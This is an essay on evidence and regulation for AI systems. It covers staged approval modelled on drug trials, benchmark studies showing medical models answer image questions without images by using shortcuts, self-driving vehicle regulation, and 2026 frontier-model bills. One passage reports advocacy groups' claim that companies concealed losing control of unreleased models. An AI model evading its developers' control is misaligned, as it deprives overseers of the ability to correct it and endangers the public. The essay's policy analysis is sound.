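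The evidence has clearly improved since 2022. There are now enough randomized trials for several reviews, and some of the trials are very large. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 trials with almost 1.7 million patients. But there is still little evidence that patients end up healthier.

### A label like "in mice"

In his interview with Research Ethics Reimagined, London recalled headlines that seem to announce a cure for Parkinson's disease until the article adds "in mice." Readers of medical news have learned what those words mean. He wants AI papers to include a similar label, such as "in silico" (only on a computer) or "proof of concept," so that nobody mistakes an early result for a finished product.

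His 2022 paper sketches a scale such labels could use, running from basic science through proof of concept and refinement to confirmatory testing in real conditions, and then to monitoring after deployment. *Artificial intelligence in orthodontics*, a review from October 2026, does something similar for dental software. One common type of tool marks anatomical landmarks on X-rays of the head. Across 19 studies, these tools placed about 80% of landmarks within 2 millimeters of the right spot, but 12 of the studies used public benchmark datasets. The reviewers identified no prospective clinical evidence and no sign that the tools changed treatment or saved time. They labeled the technology "emerging," although several companies already sell it.

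Such a label is useful to a dentist who might otherwise assume that a product on the market has passed a clinical test. A general-purpose model needs a separate label for each use, because there might be good trial evidence for using it to draft referral letters and none for using it to read X-rays.

### Answering without the picture

Developers of general-purpose models often use exam-style benchmarks to show medical ability. In the interview, London described a study, which he called "the illusion of preparedness," that tests how well those scores measure that ability. He was evidently referring to *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, each with a short case description and at least one image, and then removed the images. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the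 *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 87% to 83% on questions from *JAMA*.

This isn't necessarily cheating, since a good doctor could also guess many diagnoses from the case description. So Gu and colleagues picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the image and 38% without it, while random guessing would get 20%. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which the benchmark counts as failure even though a doctor would want the model to refuse.

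To see where the extra points came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones taken from other questions. (London remembered them replacing the right answer with "none of the above.") With all four wrong options replaced, GPT-5's score without images dropped to 20%, which is exactly chance. It had apparently been relying on familiar combinations of questions and answers. With images, the same change raised its score to 91%. In another test, the researchers swapped the image for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts, though they concede that the new images may have been harder. A score of 52% is still well above chance, so GPT-5 was using the images to some extent.

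Models released later in 2025 had the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their scores on six benchmarks when the images were missing. The models often described the missing image in detail, and in medical cases they tended to describe disease, including melanomas and heart attacks. If a patient's photo failed to upload, the doctor might get a confident diagnosis with no warning that the photo was missing. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held out from training, it beat every leading model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

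Images improve some models' scores more than others. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that on questions from that exam, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 85% with images and 74% without, while images didn't improve GPT-5.1's score. *PathoJev* (2026), which describes two models for reading tissue samples, illustrates London's worry most clearly. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 94.6% with images and the larger scored 95.1%. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1%, but the larger fell only to 86.2%. The scores with images didn't show that the larger model could answer so many of the questions without them.

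Developers can reduce the problem through training. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained ten models to decline questions paired with blank or wrong images. The models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of such inputs before training and 3–18% afterward. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, a mix-up that could easily happen in a busy hospital. In four training runs of one model, the trained versions also wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. Whether the reduction in unsupported answers justifies these wrongful refusals depends on what staff do when the system declines, which only a test in a working clinic can measure.

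### Can trials keep up?

The main objection is that trials are slow and expensive, while companies may replace a model every few months. By the time researchers report a trial's results, hospitals may have stopped using the version they tested.

Kimmelman and London faced a similar complaint about drugs. Andrew von Eschenbach, a former head of the FDA, wanted the agency to approve drugs on safety alone and establish whether they work after they reached the market. Andy Grove, a founder of the chip company Intel, wanted to collect every patient's outcomes in databases and mine them the way online shops mine purchases. Kimmelman and London reply that somebody has to find out where a treatment fails, either early, in studies designed to learn from failure, or later, in ordinary care, where the burden falls on patients if the trial is skipped.

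London argues in the interview that relying on poor evidence can take longer than gathering good evidence. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers rushed out badly controlled studies of the drug hydroxychloroquine. Their misleading results led to wide use of an ineffective treatment and made it harder to run trials of more promising ones. But this argument works better for a drug, which stays the same while researchers study it, than for software that changes during the study.

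London proposes testing AI systems in trials run within ordinary care. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which wards or clinics get a new system, then compare patients' outcomes with and without it. He wants hospitals to do this before a system becomes routine, and to keep monitoring it afterward. The size of the cardiovascular trials suggests that AI studies can sometimes recruit on a scale that few drug trials reach.

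Simpler tests can be fairly quick. The IDx-DR trial enrolled all its participants between January and July 2017. When the company produced an improved version for a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new prospective study at eight practices between March and November 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. That pace suits a product that changes every few years, but nine months is too long for a model that will be replaced sooner than that.

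*AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper that shares London's general approach, recommends silent trials for faster updates. The new version runs in the background on real patients, and staff don't see its output. Researchers can check its predictions against what happened, at no risk to anyone. A silent trial can catch a bad update, but it can't show whether doctors would have acted well on the output.

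London's framework has a gap in how it handles updates. McCradden and colleagues say that an ensemble should change as circumstances do, but they give no rule for deciding when an updated model needs a new trial. Doctors can often infer that a slightly lower dose of a drug will have a slightly weaker effect, but a new version of a model might be better on average and still be worse for some patients whom the old version served well. One reasonable solution would be to randomly assign clinics to either use the whole service, including its updates, or go without it, and to put each new version through a silent trial before it goes live. The result would show whether the service helps patients, but not how much each version contributed.

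Some outcomes take too long to appear for any of these designs to measure. Diabetic eye disease can take years to cause blindness, and no current model will still be in use by then. In such cases, the best available evidence combines several studies. One trial shows that the software finds the disease, another shows that it gets more people screened, and older research shows that early treatment saves sight. If a system leads to a treatment nobody has tested, its developer has no older research on the treatment to rely on and would have to wait for the long trial.

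## Who should control deployment, and does the drug model fit AI?

Companies rarely wait for a long trial when their product could already be earning money, unless someone makes them. Drug companies wait because American law bars them from selling a new drug until the FDA approves it. In his interview with Research Ethics Reimagined, London praised this rule because it gives a company that wants to start selling a reason to show quickly and clearly that its drug is safe and works. His most detailed plan for a similar gatekeeper for AI concerns self-driving vehicles. He developed it with David Danks, then head of Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department.

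### Why a driver is harder to test than a brake

Governments keep roads safe by testing vehicles and licensing drivers. A brake test sets fixed conditions and a required level of performance. A driving test can be short because examiners assume that a person who knows the rules and handles a simple course will cope with other roads. London and Danks (2018) argue in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that neither method works for self-driving vehicles.

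Someone or something has to recognize what situation the vehicle is in. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road suits a steady speed, so engineers can test the device on the assumption that a person has switched it on in the right place. A self-driving vehicle has to make that judgment itself. A test with fixed conditions can't check this ability, because whoever chose the conditions has already made the judgment for the vehicle.

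In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as designed, dragging her about 20 feet.

London and Danks doubt that anyone could write a performance standard for recognizing situations. That goes a little too far, since they later want their proposed regulator to set benchmarks, such as a number of hours driven in a given setting without human intervention. But they make a good case against relying on a single pass-or-fail test to cover all roads.

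### Approving the truck with its routes

London and Danks's alternative adapts the intervention ensemble, which London had helped develop for drugs. For example, a truck might carry packages from a freight terminal to a few depots along controlled roads. If its maker then sent the same truck, with the same sensors and software, to any address in a city, London and Danks would have regulators treat this as a new ensemble that needs its own evaluation, because the truck would have to handle a much wider range of situations.

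The truck would go through three phases of testing:

- **Early-phase testing** takes place in simulations and on closed tracks. Engineers vary the conditions until the truck fails, so that they learn where its limits are. If a road closure defeats it, they must either teach it to find detours or restrict where it may go.
- **Transitional testing** moves the truck to real roads under close monitoring. It starts in easy conditions and meets harder ones by design. This phase ends when the developer thinks the truck can operate independently on its routes and the regulator agrees.
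- **Confirmatory testing** measures how reliable the truck is in ordinary use over a long enough period. At first, trained engineers supervise it and log every time they have to step in. If they change the truck to fix a problem, it may have to repeat some of the earlier tests.

Approval would cover only the settings where the truck had met the benchmarks, and monitoring would continue afterward. Danks and London had outlined the scheme in a 2017 article. Rea's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process* reports that testing in that version would start in simulation and then move to real roads with trained human "co-pilots". The vehicle would then receive permits whose restrictions ease as it meets its goals.

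London and Danks consider a claim like "accident-free for two million miles" relatively uninformative, because it leaves out where and in what conditions the vehicle drove. If no accident happens in *n* miles, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Two million accident-free miles therefore rule out a rate above about one accident per 667,000 miles, for that mix of driving. But if only 20,000 of those miles were in snow, the record rules out only rates above about one accident per 6,700 miles in snow, so a city with long winters would learn very little from it.

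### The regulator and its costs

The regulator in this plan could keep a vehicle off the market until its maker produced the required evidence, monitor it after approval, and order changes. It could also compel the maker to disclose all its data from design, development and testing, but would have to keep trade secrets confidential. London and Danks expect that rival companies are unlikely to tell one another about their failures, but that an agency with access to everyone's data could use what it learned to improve the tests for all of them.

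California has a system somewhat like this. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. To deploy, a company must specify the roads and conditions its vehicles can handle. However, the company itself certifies that its tests show the vehicles are safe, whereas London and Danks want the regulator to set the benchmarks. The department suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after the San Francisco crash, and said the company had not initially shown it footage of the dragging. The department's power to halt deployment was useful, but using it depended on finding out what had happened.

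London and Danks concede that their regulator would be more invasive than existing vehicle agencies and would slow some development. They think this is probably worth it, as it is for drugs, because buyers can't judge the product for themselves and failures can kill. They also argue that careful companies would gain, since one cheap and dangerous vehicle could turn the public against all of them. But they don't estimate the delay. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if self-driving vehicles prove much safer than human drivers, holding them back for a year could result in many preventable deaths.

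London and Danks also acknowledge two political obstacles to regulation, but offer no plan for overcoming either. The benefits of regulation would be spread across the public, while a few developers would bear most of the costs and so have the strongest reason to fight it. The industry might also come to control the agency, a problem known as regulatory capture.

They also worry about consent, because a cyclist can't refuse to share the street with a vehicle under test the way a patient can refuse to join a drug trial. London and Danks reply that no laboratory can reproduce every road, so some learning on public roads is unavoidable. They think the most ethical response is to admit this and let an agency adjust or stop the experiment on the public's behalf.

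This gives the cyclist a protector but doesn't explain why she should have to bear the risk at all. London's idea of clinical equipoise could help, although the paper doesn't use it. If informed experts reasonably disagree about whether the vehicle is more dangerous than a human driver on those roads, then nobody who allows the test is knowingly giving her worse protection than she would otherwise have. Simulation has to come first for the same reason. Nobody should test the vehicle near her until there is enough evidence for experts to think it might be as safe as a human driver.

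### What AI systems owe the people they affect

Crashes are fairly easy to count, but for most other AI systems, a regulator would first need to decide what counts as harm or benefit. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) propose an answer based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be.

Let *Q* be all the ways of living open to a person, given their resources, abilities and society. Let *Q*\* be those that give them at least a decent minimum of every basic capability, such as health and the ability to reason about their own life. The function *v* scores a way of living separately on each of the person's own goals, because London and Heidari don't assume that goals such as career and family can be added into one total. *M* is the set of the person's best available lives, where any available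 alternative that does better on one goal does worse on another.

With a prime mark (′) for the situation after someone interacts with an AI system, the interaction is permissible only if both of these hold:

*Q*\*′ ≠ ∅

for every *b* in *M*, there is some *b*′ in *Q*′ such that *v*(*b*′) ⪰ *v*(*b*)

The system must leave the person at least one way of living above the decent minimum. For each of their best lives, it must also leave them an option that is at least as good on every goal they have.

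A system can avoid wronging people without benefiting them. London and Heidari say a system gives meaningful benefit if it improves either people's basic capabilities or the best lives available to them. Software for finding earthquake victims in collapsed buildings can do the first, and a model that builds a website for a shop owner who couldn't afford a programmer might do the second. A smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones to play music is convenient, but for most of them it does neither.

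The model also describes several ways of wronging people. One is domination, in which one party has enough power over another's choices to get the choice it wants, whatever the other person values. One of London and Heidari's examples is political misinformation on social media. Suppose a voter cares about the river near her home and about keeping her shop open. Supporting one party would score 3 for the river and 2 for the shop, while supporting its rival would score 1 for each. The platform's owner prefers the rival and hides the first party's record from her. The model treats information as a resource, so without it she can no longer choose to support the first party because of its record. None of her remaining options scores at least 3 for the river and 2 for the shop, so the interaction is impermissible.

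But if the owner happens to prefer the party that suits the user, she loses nothing and the interaction passes both conditions, even though the owner could have steered her the other way. London and Heidari define domination as having this power, but their formal conditions detect only its harmful use. A regulator that tested only outcomes would also miss this power. This weakens London's earlier suggestion that testing protects people from arbitrary power and strengthens the case for making companies disclose who controls a system and how.

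The conditions also apply to one person at a time. When a hospital's software gives the last place in a program to one patient, another may lose an option that has no equally good alternative. London and Heidari leave whose interests should come first to later work. Their model is therefore more useful for deciding what a regulator should look for than for settling disputes between people.

### The rules for medical AI

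London also helped write the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, according to Research Ethics Reimagined. These general-purpose models can handle images and other data as well as text. The guidance says developers should involve patients and clinicians from the start, and design models to perform well-defined tasks with the accuracy those tasks need. It says governments should have an agency assess and approve models intended for health care, as far as their resources allow. After a large-scale release, governments should require independent audits, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

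American practice is less demanding than the phrase "FDA-style" suggests, because the FDA regulates medical AI as a device. Most device makers need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and they can often do that without a trial on patients. This helps explain why London found so little prospective evidence behind approved AI devices. The FDA can also approve a plan that lists the updates a maker expects to make and the tests each must pass. Such a plan partly settles when an updated model needs new evidence, at least for changes the maker can foresee.

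American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This lets an explanation replace a regulator's check, and London's argument about plausible but false medical theories is a good reason to resist that substitution.

The FDA's authority depends largely on what a maker intends its product to do. A company that sells a general-purpose model without medical claims can mostly avoid device review, even if many doctors consult the model.

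### Licensing the most capable models

Regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, has developed separately. In July 2026, the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing them before release, though *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) questioned whether it was really voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) had described it as a licensing system in practice. The administration hadn't published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. London and Danks want a regulator partly to give the public credible assurance, and unpublished rules provide little of it.

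*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers need approval | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government safety standards |
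| Who does the testing | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval in form, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability would give bystanders a claim to compensation, which the vehicle proposal doesn't mention. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer.

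Supporters of a strong regulator point to the companies' record. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups wanted government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. Critics of fixed rules answer that the technology changes too fast. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance group Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better if the verifiers were accountable for real-world outcomes.

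Competition among verifiers could produce better tests, but verifiers might also compete to be lenient if companies choose and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that requiring approval before release is only as effective as the agency's capacity to assess each model.

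In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice says that audits and data sharing under an earlier bill could expose trade secrets. London and Danks anticipated this objection in 2018, but their answer relies on the agency's ability to keep secrets. Secrecy is harder to guarantee when many private verifiers see the data.

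### Does the analogy hold for general-purpose models?

London doesn't propose an approval scheme for frontier models in the vehicle paper, *Beneficent Intelligence*, or the 2026 interview. The WHO guidance comes closest, but it is the work of a group and covers only health. He and Heidari suggest that systems that respect people's basic interests and life plans would be less likely to cause catastrophes, but they don't design a regulator to ensure this. Whether staged approval can be extended to frontier models therefore has to be judged on the idea's merits, and London shouldn't get credit or blame for the bills.

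Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, which is an obvious problem for regulating it like a drug. Drug regulation already tolerates some unlisted uses, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that aren't on its label. But those doctors have medical training, and the drug has at least one tested use. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have no medical training, and the model may have no approved medical use.

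London and Danks's truck example suggests a partial solution. A general-purpose model on its own is like the truck before anyone has chosen its routes. But a hospital service that uses the model to draft referral letters has a defined task, known users and a way to check results, so a regulator could approve the service in stages. Each stage could allow the service to do more, just as each of the truck's stages allows it to go more places. For example, the service might first draft letters for a doctor to sign, and only later send routine ones itself.

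Approving each service would not deal with people who misuse a model, since someone planning a cyberattack won't apply for permission. This is a good reason to test the underlying model too. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). This threshold is a reasonable way to find models with dangerous abilities, but it doesn't measure how much harm a particular use could do. For example, a small model that decides which emergency patients to treat first could fall below it.

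Drugs also differ from AI in that they harm nobody while they sit in a company's storeroom, so regulators can wait until the company wants to give them to people. A frontier model that can act on computer networks may cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. Testing before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act draft would require, therefore makes more sense for AI than requiring approval only before sale.

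The biggest difference is whether developers must show benefit. American law has required evidence that new drugs are safe since 1938, and in 1962 Congress also required evidence that they work. The frontier proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, resemble the 1938 law because they focus on danger. A license under the MONITOR Act would not show that a model helps patients, and a hospital that treated it as proof of benefit would make the mistake London warns about.

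Adding a benefit test for the whole model wouldn't solve this. Drug regulators weigh harms against benefits for a particular group of patients, so they can approve a highly toxic chemotherapy for cancer but would never approve it for headaches. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and no trial could weigh their combined benefits against the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator of frontier models has to decide how much danger is acceptable in any model, however useful. Evidence of benefit has to come from trials of particular uses, which none of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would require.
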